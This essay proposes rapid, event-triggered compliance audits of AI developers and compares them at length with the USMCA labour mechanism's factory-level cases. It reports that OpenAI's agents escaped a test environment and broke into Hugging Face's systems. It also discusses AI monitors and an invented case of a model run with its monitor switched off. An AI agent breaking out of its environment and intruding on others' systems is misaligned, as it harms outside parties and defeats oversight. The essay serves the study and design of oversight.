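# Rapid, targeted compliance audits of individual AI developers

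## What is a rapid, targeted audit of an AI developer?

A rapid, targeted audit of an AI developer checks whether one company, or one AI system it runs, complies with rules that already apply to it. A specific event, such as a complaint or an accident, triggers the audit, which finishes within days or weeks. If the company refuses to cooperate or fails to correct a violation, it faces a penalty that the authorities set in advance. A developer is a company that trains AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An organisation that only uses such models in its own work or products is a deployer.

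A rapid, targeted audit has five parts: a trigger, a scope, a deadline, access to evidence, and a penalty held in reserve. Trade law already combines them. The closest working model is the labour mechanism of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), under which governments investigate single factories on short deadlines and can freeze a factory's trade benefits in the meantime. In AI policy, the parts have mostly come up separately. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, suggested that regulators might need the power to demand information, conduct site investigations and require audits, but it mentioned site investigations only briefly and gave no deadline for them.

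### What an auditor meets at a developer

Developers create a model in a training run, in which a cluster of specialised chips adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, for weeks or months until the model does well on its training tasks. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so developers guard them closely. The computing power used in a run, usually shortened to compute, is a rough measure of the run's size. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cut-off at one year behind the state of the art.

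Outsiders can usually use a model only after its release, through a chat window or an API (an interface through which other software sends it requests), while employees use it earlier. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) includes in this both internal testing and the use of models to write code, run experiments and train or monitor other models. Some of these models are never released to the public. Many work as agents, carrying out long chains of steps on a computer, such as opening files and running programs, with little human direction. Each session can leave a log, or transcript. Staff could not read all the transcripts, so developers run monitors, often other AI models, that flag suspicious sessions for human review.

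The paperwork includes the developer's safety framework and its incident reports. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models and for responding when they reach dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) reported in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that twelve companies had such a framework in May 2025, and that outsiders and many insiders often cannot tell whether a company follows it. Incident reports record what went wrong and how staff responded.

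Homewood and colleagues sort audit evidence into structural (organisation charts, published policies), procedural (internal reports on how the company carries out its policies), operational (such as staff interviews) and technical (code, monitoring systems). Charts and policies mostly show what a company intends to do, so an auditor needs access to staff and systems to find out what it did in a given week.

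### The five parts

A rapid, targeted audit needs a trigger. Charnock and colleagues list possible ones: a jump in capability, a change to monitoring or to what agents may do, a serious incident, or evidence that a safeguard has failed. Many of these events aren't visible from outside the company, so an outside body depends on the developer or an employee to report them. Legal reporting duties only partly solve this problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting in California, because the state's definition of a critical safety incident is based on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

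An audit's scope determines who is answerable and for which duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models, because a threshold tied to a model's features, such as its training compute, soon goes out of date, and much of the risk comes from the software and computing power around the model. A targeted audit can hold the company answerable and still examine a single duty. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction error", the mistake of judging a whole from one part, and a targeted audit invites this error because it examines only one part. A clean result on one model's monitoring is not a finding about the company's other models or its security.

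The scope also determines what kind of work the auditor does. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true or a specific duty has been met. For example, the auditor might check the amount of compute a developer says it used for a training run against the records. Evaluation means judging how capable or safe a system is, for example by testing whether a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Evaluation is open-ended, since a failed attempt may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough, so a rapid audit should rely on verification wherever the rule allows. Homewood and colleagues similarly distinguish compliance (whether the company followed its framework) from adequacy (whether the framework is any good). A month might be enough to determine compliance. They also tend to use "audit" for checks against legal duties and "review" where the standard is voluntary.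 The distinction matters because many safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, and a penalty needs a law or a contract behind it.

A rapid audit differs from an ordinary investigation because it has a fixed deadline. Some reviews continue until the evidence is sufficient, but a rapid audit ends on its set date even if lines of inquiry are still open. Both sides can plan around the deadline, but the auditor may run out of time, so the rules should let the auditor report that it could not reach a conclusion, and why, instead of having to choose between pass and fail. If the reason is that the developer refused access without justification, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference, as is established practice in other kinds of audit.

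Access covers systems, people and documents. Charnock and colleagues expect most assessments to need all three so that evaluators can check one against another. For example, a log may conflict with a policy, and an engineer may be able to explain the discrepancy. Goyal and colleagues say auditors also need data (in their experiments, the number of queries an auditor may put to a model) and compute of their own, and found that these can sometimes make up for shallower access to the model. European law already provides some of this access. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists European authorities' powers, which include unannounced on-site inspections, entry to business premises, and full access to documentation and, under certain conditions, source code.

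The regulator uses the reserved penalty only if the developer refuses to cooperate or leaves a violation uncorrected. Anderljung and colleagues list the usual options, from publishing the offender's name to fines to excluding it from the market. Setting the penalty in advance means the regulator doesn't have to argue about it during the audit. In a short audit, the penalty for stalling probably matters more than the penalty for the violation itself, because a company that can delay every request by a week can largely defeat a month-long audit. A provisional measure, by contrast, is a temporary restriction, such as a ban on offering a model, that applies before the final finding.

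### Licences, scheduled audits, launch tests and lawsuits

A licence requires a developer to get permission before starting an activity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how a government could introduce licensing in stages. Developers would first notify the government of a planned frontier training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need a regulator's approval to begin. Anderljung and colleagues thought licences were warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and feared that requiring them for the models of 2023 could burden developers disproportionately.

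A government can also impose something like licensing without a statute. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials had no specific authority to block a release and no concrete threshold for doing so, and Ball, by then a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Under a system of rapid audits, by contrast, a developer would be free to train and release models until someone had a specific reason to audit it.

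Scheduled audits happen at set times, whether or not anything has happened at the company. Illinois's first annual independent compliance audits are due in 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's law-firm overview of the new rules. Federal arrangements are voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the Trump administration that they would hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement that the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). A regular schedule lets auditors check whether the company has fixed last year's faults, but it also gives the company time to tidy up before the audit, as Charnock and colleagues note. Auditors may also not examine a violation in February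 until most of a year later.

Voluntary testing before launch mainly evaluates the product, and much less the company's conduct. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that the developers then addressed. Outside testers typically use an API to test a version that the developer supplies. A model that the company never intends to release may not be tested this way at all.

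Lawsuits mostly come after harm has occurred. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT carries a risk of violence and lacks parental controls. The Swedish business outlet Dagens PS reported in *AI-jättarnas mörkaste vecka* that the state was also pursuing a criminal inquiry into a gunman's use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting in April 2025. Courts can force companies to hand over evidence that no voluntary reviewer would see. Charnock and colleagues cite a US federal court that made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. But a judgment will usually come too late to stop a practice that lasts a few weeks.

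### An invented case: the unmonitored model

Take an invented developer, Larkfield. Its safety framework promises that whenever staff use a model above a certain capability as an agent inside the company, a monitor will read every session and a human will look at every flag within a day. A law binds Larkfield to the framework. In March an engineer tells the regulator that one research team has been running an unreleased model for eleven days with the monitor switched off, because it slowed their experiments. The regulator has 30 days, and by the end of them it would need to know:

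1. What did the framework, in the version then in force, promise, and did the promise cover unreleased models?
2. Did the model run on those eleven days, on which machines and for whom?
3. How much of its activity passed through the monitor?
4. Who allowed the exemption, and did the framework give that person the right to?
5. What did the model do in the unmonitored sessions, and did anyone record an incident?
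6. Is the monitor on now?

Nearly all of this work is verification, so the regulator does not have to decide whether the model is dangerous or whether Larkfield's monitor would have caught anything. Charnock and colleagues list the records that would help: figures for the share of agent activity that is monitored, the rules that assign activity to stronger or weaker monitors, sample transcripts, the queue of flags awaiting review, and incident logs.

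The second question is harder to answer than it looks, because the monitor's own records will be blank for any days it was off. The auditor therefore needs an independent record of the model's activity. The natural one is the company's record of how much compute each team used, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track this. Answering the fifth question could take the whole month if the team's agents were busy, so a sensible regulator would read only a sample.

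### Why the hurry, and what it costs

Speed matters because what the auditors examine keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust models and the software around them. Charnock and colleagues make the same point about monitoring, which changes with each new internal use. By the next annual audit, Larkfield might have replaced the model, rebuilt the monitor and lost the engineer to a competitor. If the monitor is still off, waiting also prolongs the violation.

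The argument against rapid audits is that they can detect little. According to Brundage and colleagues, an auditor with only a few weeks takes the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment, or gaps between documentation and actual practice. Larkfield's alleged offence is a gap of this last kind. The few on-site inquiries so far are not very reassuring either. METR's first, at Anthropic in March 2026, took one evaluator three weeks and covered only a subset of the company's agent monitoring. At OpenAI that summer, three researchers had six days to work on seven agreed questions.

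Those limits apply to a general examination of a system, in which the auditor starts without a lead. The Larkfield engineer has supplied a team, a model and eleven dates, so the auditor has much less to search. But these details don't help the auditor overcome concealment. If the team has deleted its logs, 30 days may be just enough time to establish that they are gone.

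## How does the USMCA check a single factory quickly?

The USMCA, which replaced the trade pact NAFTA in July 2020, lets the United States act against one factory in Mexico without starting a dispute over Mexican policy as a whole. If US officials believe that a plant is stopping its workers from choosing a union, they can ask Mexico to investigate within 45 days, and on the same day they can put the plant's customs bills on hold. A plant that doesn't correct the violation can lose its tariff-free access to the US market. Annex 31-A of the agreement sets the rules for this procedure, called the Facility-Specific Rapid Response Labor Mechanism. Annex 31-B creates a near-identical mechanism between Canada and Mexico.

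The governments designed the mechanism because many Mexican workers belonged to "protection unions", which signed contracts with employers without consulting the workers they claimed to represent. Mexico rewrote its labour law in 2019 so that workers could vote on their contracts in secret, and set a deadline of May 2023 for the full reform. Democrats in the US Congress doubted that the reform would last and made the mechanism a condition of their support for the trade deal. *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement* (Bown and Claussen, 2024) suggests that Mexico's government may have had its own reason to accept, since enforcement from abroad would make it harder for later governments to drop the reform when employers lobbied them to.

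### From petition to penalty

Anyone can file a petition with the US government, and workers can send anonymous tips through a web form or a phone line. A committee chaired jointly by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) and the Labor Department has 30 days to decide whether the evidence is credible and sufficient. The committee can also open a case itself. In May 2026, the miners' union Los Mineros filed a petition complaining that Newmont's Peñasquito mine had dismissed workers for union activity. According to USTR's *United States Seeks Mexico's Review of Alleged Denial of Workers' Rights* (2026), the committee accepted the petition, and the United States asked Mexico for a review and suspended the mine's customs settlement.

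The 30-day screening comes from US law, and the other limits below come from the treaty text published by Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the petition | US committee | 30 days |
| Say whether it will review the plant | Mexico | 10 days from the US request |
| Review the plant and try to fix any violation | Mexico | 45 days from the US request |
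| Agree on a remedy, if Mexico finds a violation | Both governments | 10 days |
| Draw the panel by lot | Treaty secretariat | 3 business days from the request for a panel |
| Confirm that the petition is complete | Panel | 5 business days |
| Consent to a verification | Mexico | 7 business days |
| Carry out the verification | Panel | 30 days after Mexico receives the panel's request |
| Decide | Panel | 30 days after the verification |
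| Give notice of a penalty | United States | 5 business days |

Mexico always has the first chance to investigate. If it declines or doesn't answer within the ten days, the United States can go straight to a panel. If Mexico investigates and finds a violation, the two governments try to agree on a "course of remediation". The treaty doesn't specify what this must contain, but plans have included a new union vote with outside observers, back pay for dismissed workers and a company promise to stay neutral between unions. The United States can't impose a penalty while an agreed plan is running. If the governments later disagree about whether the plant has complied, Mexico can take the question to a panel, and the United States has to wait for the panel's decision.

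A panel has three experts in labour law: one from a US list, one from a Mexican list, and one from a joint list of people who are citizens of neither country. The panel asks the Mexican government, not the company, for permission to verify the facts. Mexico can refuse, and seven business days of silence count as a refusal. The panel takes a refusal into account when it decides, which resembles the adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits. The panel can also hold interference with a visit against Mexico. It has to hear both governments, publish its decision, say how severe the violation was and, where it can, name the people responsible.

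If Mexico finds nothing wrong and the United States immediately requests a panel, the time limits add up to about five months from petition to penalty. If the two countries agree on a remedy, they should do so within 85 days of the petition.

Penalties increase for repeat violations. For a first violation, the United States can withdraw the tariff preference for goods made at the plant, or impose penalties on its goods or services. If the plant already has one adverse determination, or if its owner has one at another plant making the same or related products, the penalties can extend to those products too. After two such determinations, the United States can refuse entry to the goods.

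Each penalty must be proportionate to the violation, and the United States must lift it as soon as the governments agree that the plant has fixed the violation. If they disagree, a panel decides within 30 days of Mexico's request. If Mexico loses, it must wait 180 days before asking again, which discourages it from claiming success too early. A government that uses the mechanism in bad faith can lose the right to use it for two years.

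### The customs freeze

The company comes under pressure on the first day of a case, well before any tariff penalties, which come at the end. Goods that meet the USMCA's rules normally enter duty-free, but customs officials settle the final duty some time after the goods arrive, a step called liquidation. When the United States sends its request to Mexico, USTR can ask the Treasury to suspend liquidation for everything from the plant. The factory keeps working and its goods keep crossing the border, but the importer no longer knows what it will owe on them.

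This provisional measure also leaves shipments open to a later penalty. Once a panel has found a violation, the US statute, in the copy on congress.wiki, allows the government to apply duties and penalties to shipments still awaiting settlement. A company that drags out the case therefore increases the number of shipments on which it may have to pay. For a pickup truck with a hypothetical customs value of $30,000, the ordinary 25% US tariff would be $7,500, and a large plant can ship many such trucks during a review.

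The freeze has less effect on a plant that exports little directly. Many of the accused plants make parts such as brakes or steering wheels, and may sell them to another Mexican factory that builds them into cars. Bown and Claussen say it is legally unsettled whether the United States could penalise such parts once they are in a finished vehicle.

The freeze is also hard on companies, since the United States needs only a good-faith belief to impose it. Parent companies often first learn of an allegation when the US government announces the freeze, according to Brookings' *The track record of the USMCA Rapid Response Mechanism* (2024), a think-tank review of the early cases. The main safeguard is that the freeze is easy to undo. Nobody seizes goods or closes a factory, and settlement must resume at once if the governments agree or a panel finds that there was no violation.

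### Which rights and which workplaces

The mechanism covers only freedom of association (including the right to form and join a union) and collective bargaining. A worker can't use it to complain about unsafe machinery, child labour or unpaid overtime, unless the complaint is really about union rights. This keeps the factual questions fairly narrow, such as whether a company dismissed people for backing a union or whether someone tampered with a vote.

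A "covered facility" must meet two tests. It must make goods or supply services that the two countries trade, or that compete with the other country's goods or services. It must also belong to a priority sector, which means manufacturing, services or mining. These sectors include airlines and call centres as well as car plants. The mechanism does not cover agriculture.

The obligations formally apply to both countries, but they barely bind American employers. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026) explains that Mexico can bring a claim over a US plant only where there is an enforced order of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that rules on union disputes. The workers must therefore already have won under the American system. The early Brookings review estimated that only a handful of facilities a year would qualify, and Mexico has never used the mechanism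 against a US plant.

### The record so far

The United States opened two cases under the mechanism in 2021, three in 2022, 13 in 2023 and 13 in 2024, according to the list in USTR's December 2024 fact sheet, *The USMCA Rapid Response Mechanism Delivers for Workers*. The first five cases were all in the car industry. From mid-2023 the cases spread to a jeans factory, mines, a cargo airline, a call centre and a food plant.

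Six more cases in the first half of 2025 brought the total to 37, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025), which summarises a study by the group's trade programme, Rethink Trade. The Congressional Research Service put the total at about 40 in August 2026, but Infobae's *México, el único "acusado" del T-MEC* (2026) had already counted 48 by mid-July. Infobae also reported that the car industry accounted for 61% of complaints at the start of 2026. Only six cases have involved a panel.

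In cases closed by late 2023, the time from petition to the end of the customs freeze ranged from 81 days at the plastics maker Unique Fabricating to 132 days at General Motors. That is close to the treaty's timetable and fast for an international labour dispute. Under CAFTA, an earlier agreement with Central American countries, American and Guatemalan unions complained in April 2008 that Guatemala was failing to enforce its labour laws. The ruling came in June 2017, and the unions lost because the arbitrators were not persuaded that the failures had affected trade.

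The 81- and 132-day figures leave out some of the work, however. Both governments usually kept monitoring the plant for several months after the freeze ended. When a case began with a tip or the officials' own inquiries, the start date of the US review is also not public.

USTR claimed in its fact sheet that the first 31 cases had directly benefited nearly 42,000 workers and brought them almost $6 million in back pay and benefits. Fifteen cases included back pay, twelve led to reinstatements, and eleven gave workers an independent union. These figures come from an administration that was proud of the policy. Most of the money, about $4.2 million, went to 1,186 workers at a single Goodyear tyre plant, which had been paying less than an industry-wide contract required. Another $600,000 or more went to workers at Tridonex, a car-parts maker, so most of the other plants can have paid only small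 sums.

A later assessment, Brookings (2026), reports that by September 2024 the cases in the car sector had led to eight major collective bargaining contracts covering 21,348 workers. Raises averaged 8.5% when inflation was 5.5%. But Mexico has more than five million manufacturing workers, and the assessment found no effect on wages in the wider economy.

Congress set aside $30 million over eight years to monitor Mexico's compliance and $180 million to help Mexico carry out its reforms. The Labor Department sent five full-time employees to the US embassy and consulates in Mexico, and USTR hired extra lawyers. Mexico itself had appropriated more than $70 million for new labour courts, inspectors and related bodies. Spread over 40 cases, the $30 million for monitoring alone comes to about $750,000 a case, although it also pays for work that never leads to a case.

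### General Motors at Silao

The Silao plant, in central Mexico, builds Chevrolet Silverado and GMC Sierra pickups. In 2021, someone destroyed ballots while its workers were voting on whether to keep a contract signed by a union affiliated with the CTM, Mexico's long-dominant labour confederation. Mexican officials had already acted against the union and employees implicated in the tampering, but the United States decided that workers were still being denied their rights and asked Mexico for a review on 12 May.

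According to the 2024 Brookings review, Mexico had been pursuing the union and individual employees. The US freeze added a financial reason for General Motors to make sure the next vote was clean, since the company faced the 25% tariff on its trucks. Workers then voted again and rejected the old contract. In February 2022, more than 5,000 people voted in an election that a new union, SINTTIA, won. That May the union signed a contract with an 8.5% raise, and less than a year later it negotiated another 10%.

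In this case, the governments settled the customs question in 132 days, but the workers didn't get a new union until nine months after the US request, or a new contract until a year after it. Inflation was between 7% and 8% in those years, so the first raise was worth only about a percentage point in real terms. The bigger change was that workers could now replace their representatives.

It was also close to an ideal first case, because the brand was famous, the tariff was high, the workforce was large and the evidence concerned a single vote. Few of the later plants had all four features.

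### The San Martín mine and the slow panels

The first panel case went badly for the United States. It concerned Grupo México's San Martín mine in Zacatecas, which produces lead, zinc and copper. On 16 June 2023 the US government asked for a review, alleging that the company had resumed operations during a strike and was bargaining with a group of workers that had no legal authority to represent the others. Mexico found no violation and argued that the case was outside the mechanism, and in August the United States requested a panel.

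According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Mexico prevails in first USMCA RRM panel decision* (2024), the panel asked whether the mine was a covered facility, whether the claim rested on Mexican legislation that the USMCA covers, and whether the events had happened before the agreement took effect. The panel agreed that the mine was a covered facility, but concluded that the long-running dispute probably still fell under the labour law that Mexico had replaced in 2019. It therefore found that it had no jurisdiction and did not decide whether the company had violated anyone's rights.

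The panel called the history of the dispute "highly unusual and unlikely to repeat itself", and the ruling has not stopped later cases. Still, the panel took most of a year to conclude that it couldn't answer the question the United States had asked. A rapid audit of an AI developer could fail in the same way if the conduct began before the relevant law took effect.

The panel also missed the treaty's deadlines. It started work on 30 August 2023, so it should have finished verifying by early October and decided by early November. It didn't begin its two-day on-site verification until 26 February 2024, and the governments published the decision on 13 May. At the start, with a five-day limit and very short submissions from both sides, the panel did little more than confirm that the petition was complete on its face. It then had to work out its procedure from rules written for ordinary disputes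 between states.

A later panel was even slower, so inexperience doesn't explain all of the delay. In August 2024 the United States asked for a review of Camino Rojo, a gold and silver mine owned by the Canadian company Orla Mining. Mexico agreed that there had been a violation, but the two governments couldn't agree on a remedy. USTR's *United States Requests USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Dispute Settlement Panel* (2024) announced the request for a panel on 12 December. Under the treaty's time limits, a decision was due by about the end of February 2025. The USMCA Rapid Response Labor Panel's *Panel's Final Determination* (2026) is dated 13 February 2026, almost a year later.

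The panel ruled for the United States in March. The labour-rights group Maquila Solidarity Network reported that the panel confirmed managers had interfered with the workers' rights and had failed to respond when workers who backed Los Mineros received death threats and asked for help. The procedure took nearly 18 months, which is hardly a rapid response for workers who have received death threats.

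### Criticisms and replies

The most serious criticism is that the mechanism has been producing less for workers. Rethink Trade found that new unions and contracts were more common in the first few years, and that most cases opened since 2023 had produced neither. By mid-2025, governments had closed 32 cases, half of them as "resolved during review", a label the treaty doesn't define. It is unclear whether this outcome counts as a first offence if the company faces another case, so a company might go through several reviews without facing heavier penalties. Some standard remedies also look weak. At the call-centre company Atento, a panel report showed that a neutrality statement and staff training had not brought lasting change.

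Part of the decline may also come from a change in the type of case. Many of the early cases concerned the one-off votes in which workers approved or rejected their existing contracts, and Mexico's deadline for those votes was 1 May 2023. A rigged vote is easy to rerun, and rejecting a contract gives a new union an opening that cases about dismissals and harassment don't offer. If this explanation is right, the mechanism was best at supporting a reform with a deadline, and the later cases are closer to what it can do in normal times. The record on reinstatement is better, since nearly two-thirds of concluded cases got dismissed workers their jobs back.

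Defenders also point to effects outside the accused plants. The 2024 Brookings review reported that some Mexican companies had sought legal advice on how to avoid attracting attention, and the 2026 assessment suggests that fear of a case helps explain why an independent union succeeded at a 3M factory that never faced one. These effects are plausible but hard to measure. Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers, an American union that has backed several petitions, accepts that there may be a demonstration effect but says the mechanism "has not actually changed the reality" for Mexican workers.

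Critics of the mechanism's uneven reach have a strong case. Every US request has concerned a plant in Mexico, and most have involved the same industry. Opportimes' *Industrial policy in the USMCA includes the MLRR* reports that Mexico's car manufacturers' association has asked for the right to bring complaints against American and Canadian plants. Defenders usually reply that the imbalance was deliberate, because the mechanism was meant to deal with Mexico's much lower wages and long tradition of protection unions. This explains why most cases would be Mexican, but not why an American plant that commits the same violation should be almost out of reach.

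USTR told Congress in December 2025 that enforcement remained insufficient and uneven, and that this hurt American competitiveness. Officials can choose which petitions to accept, and they reveal little about how they choose. Rethink Trade needed a freedom-of-information request to learn that people had filed 56 petitions in the first five years. Because the committee doesn't publish its reasons for rejecting petitions, outsiders can't tell whether it bases its decisions on the evidence or on trade policy.

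Companies object that the governments negotiate remedies without them. The annex doesn't require officials to consult the employer, and they rarely have, even though the remediation plans give employers a list of duties. Some labour groups agree that this is a mistake, because a company that had no part in a plan is less likely to carry it out.

Funding has also become a problem. The US grants paid for digital registers of unions and contracts and strengthened a conciliation system that has handled more than 3.5 million requests, according to Expansión's *Además del Mundial, México enfrenta una prueba laboral clave en el T-MEC* (2026). The Trump administration cancelled these assistance programmes in 2025, and Mexico has cut the budgets of its own labour institutions. In 2026 the Labor Department announced about $23 million in new funding for enforcement in Mexico, which only partly replaces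 a programme several times as large.

Some Mexicans see the mechanism as foreign interference in domestic law enforcement. The treaty partly addresses this objection by having Mexico investigate first and requiring its consent to any verification. But the freeze applies whatever Mexico decides, and at Silao the United States acted while Mexican authorities were already dealing with the case. Mexico still supports the mechanism, but it now asks for more evidence and wants the United States to make requests only as a last resort.

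### The 2026 treaty review

The USMCA requires the three countries to review the agreement after six years. At the review in July 2026, Mexico and Canada wanted to renew it for another 16 years, but the United States refused to do so "in its current form". The agreement, including the mechanism, remains in force until 2036, and the countries will review it every year until they renew it or it expires. The United States and Mexico are still negotiating, including on labour.

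The proposals differ in their aims. Mexico wants more reciprocity, while industry associations want clearer procedures and a role in them. In Trade Justice Network's *Canadian and Mexican unions call for improved labour rights protections* (2026), unions and campaign groups from Canada and Mexico ask for the mechanism to cover agriculture and digital platforms, to apply fully to the United States and Canada, and to protect other rights such as a safe workplace and freedom from forced labour. They also complain of flawed investigations and excessive delays by panels.

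Rethink Trade proposes more technical changes. It would shorten Mexico's 45-day review, count a case "resolved during review" as a first offence, and require governments to consult petitioners about remedies and disclose investigators' findings while protecting witnesses. These changes would mostly repair the existing procedure. Adding many new rights is riskier, because a panel that struggles to decide within 30 days whether a company interfered with a union would struggle more to judge the safety of a whole factory.

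### What made speed possible

Unions and campaign groups had usually built the case before the review period began. They researched each petition extensively and had members inside the plant who knew who had been dismissed and when. The mechanism therefore depends on people who can be punished for talking. Teksid Hierro, a maker of engine parts, fired seven workers after a US labour attaché interviewed them, and the remediation plan didn't get them their jobs back.

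The investigators were also already in place. American labour staff were working in Mexico, and the Mexican labour ministry could legally enter plants and question managers. Mexico could organise a new vote because it had just set up institutions to do so. The 45-day limit would have been hard to meet if each case had begun with hiring inspectors.

The United States controlled the border, so it could put pressure on a company without first winning in court or getting Mexico's agreement. In the Tridonex case, Mexico refused the US request because the events predated the USMCA. USTR then reached an agreement directly with the American parent company, Cardone. Even so, the old union held off its rival for more than a year, partly through appeals to Mexico's Supreme Court.

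This pressure works only on a company that wants to stay in business. VU Manufacturing, a maker of car interiors with fewer than 500 workers, was already close to bankruptcy when the first petition arrived. After a second case in 2023, the governments agreed on a remediation plan, but the company closed the plant instead of carrying it out. A few months later the United States opened a case over an alleged blacklist at another factory in the same town, which suggests that some of VU's former workers had trouble finding new jobs.

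The checks were quick mainly because the two governments usually agreed. By the end of 2024 they had settled 22 of the first 31 cases between themselves, where each could hold the other to the timetable. Cases that reached a panel lacked this pressure to stay on schedule, and Annex 31-A contains no penalty for a panel that misses its deadline.

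## How does an AI laboratory differ from an ordinary workplace?

The labour mechanism works on factories partly because they are easy to find, enter and understand. AI developers are harder to inspect in most respects, although a few of the differences help the auditor.

### An address and a rented cloud

*Corporate Accountability by Treaty* (Claussen and Bown, 2023) describes the labour mechanism as the first agreement that lets one government enforce another's labour law at a single worksite. Focusing on one worksite suits a car plant, where the workers, managers and personnel files are all at one address. An AI developer's engineers, by contrast, may be in San Francisco, in London or at home, while its model runs in distant data centres that often belong to another company. OpenAI rents computing power from Microsoft and Oracle, among others, and Anthropic rents it from Amazon and Google.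 An inspector in one of these data centres would see rows of near-identical machines and could not tell which model was running on them.

This slows an audit less than one might expect, because the auditor rarely needs to see the machines. The useful records are available from any authorised laptop, and a cloud company keeps its own records. In the invented Larkfield case, the auditor had to find out whether a model had run on days when its monitor was off. A cloud company's bills wouldn't identify the model, but they would show whether the team's chips had been in use, and Larkfield couldn't edit them. However, the auditor would also need legal power over the cloud company. Google owns many of its data centres, so for those there is no separate company to ask.

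The treaty's penalties also fit goods better than services. Claussen and Bown note that for a service business the agreement mentions only "penalties", without specifying them. Developers mostly sell services, so a rule that copied the treaty would have no equivalent to the customs freeze for most of their business.

### Evidence that can change in minutes

Many of the hazards a safety inspector looks for are visible, such as a missing guard on a press or a locked fire exit. US law makes it a crime to give an employer unauthorised notice of an inspection by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), because even a day's warning gives a manager time to fix them. In a union case, investigators rely more on ballots, dismissal letters and witnesses who remember what a supervisor told them.

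At an AI developer, the evidence is mostly logs, settings and messages. An engineer can switch a monitoring system back on before an auditor gets past reception, so a surprise visit achieves little unless the company has kept a record of the earlier settings. Companies often have this record because software teams normally use tools that track who changed a file and when. An auditor can also search a million log entries for a date far faster than they could interview the workers on a night shift.

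Digital evidence makes a fast audit easier if the law requires the developer to keep it and lets the auditor order its preservation on the first day. Without those two rules, the audit is harder than one at a factory. If a factory manager fires a union organiser, the organiser's colleagues will probably remember it. But a deleted log may be impossible to recover, and if automated agents did the work, there may be no person who saw what happened.

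### Settled rights and loose promises

A union case concerns whether workers could choose their representatives freely, a right with a long legal history. Safety law can be even more exact. OSHA's rules for general industry require fall protection at most open edges four feet or more above the next level, and an inspector can check that with a tape measure. OSHA also enforces a vague "general duty" to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, but mainly where no specific rule applies.

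AI law relies more on general duties than workplace law does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but leaves much of the content to the companies. If a company promises that a monitor will read every session, an auditor can check that in days, but if it promises only "appropriate" monitoring, the two sides could spend the whole month arguing about what counts as appropriate.

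This is probably the most serious obstacle to speed, and rapid audits could make it worse. They would be hardest on companies with the clearest promises, which would give every company a reason to make vaguer ones. A regulator would have to set some minimum commitments itself, worded so that an auditor can test them.

### A dozen companies and not many inspectors

OSHA reports that it and its state partners have had roughly 1,850 inspectors for more than eight million worksites, so most employers can expect never to be inspected. No labour inspectorate could get to know every factory in advance, but an authority could do this for the dozen or so AI developers with safety frameworks. Before anything went wrong, it could learn how each one names its models, where it keeps its logs and whom to contact outside working hours, which would save days at the start of a case.

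The shortage of expertise makes the auditor's job harder. A labour inspector can use much the same skills at a brake factory and at a mine. An AI auditor has to understand one company's training and monitoring systems, whose details are mostly confidential. Brundage and colleagues want audit teams to have deep knowledge of AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest that organisations without all of it could subcontract or form consortia. Assembling a consortium after a complaint arrives would use up much of a 30-day audit.

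The organisations that could carry out these audits are also small. CNBC (2026) reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading laboratories have thousands. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Funding is evidently growing, but training people who can understand an unfamiliar company's systems in a week will take longer. Many of the people who can already do this have probably worked for a developer or want to.

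### Who gets hurt

When a factory breaks labour law, the people harmed usually work there, so they notice what has happened and know whom to blame. An AI developer's failures mostly hurt outsiders, who, as Brundage and colleagues observe, have little ability to scrutinise the systems that affect them. For example, Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026, but according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A victim in this position can describe the damage but can't name the developer, the team or the broken rule, so the auditor starts with a much weaker lead than a dismissed worker could supply.

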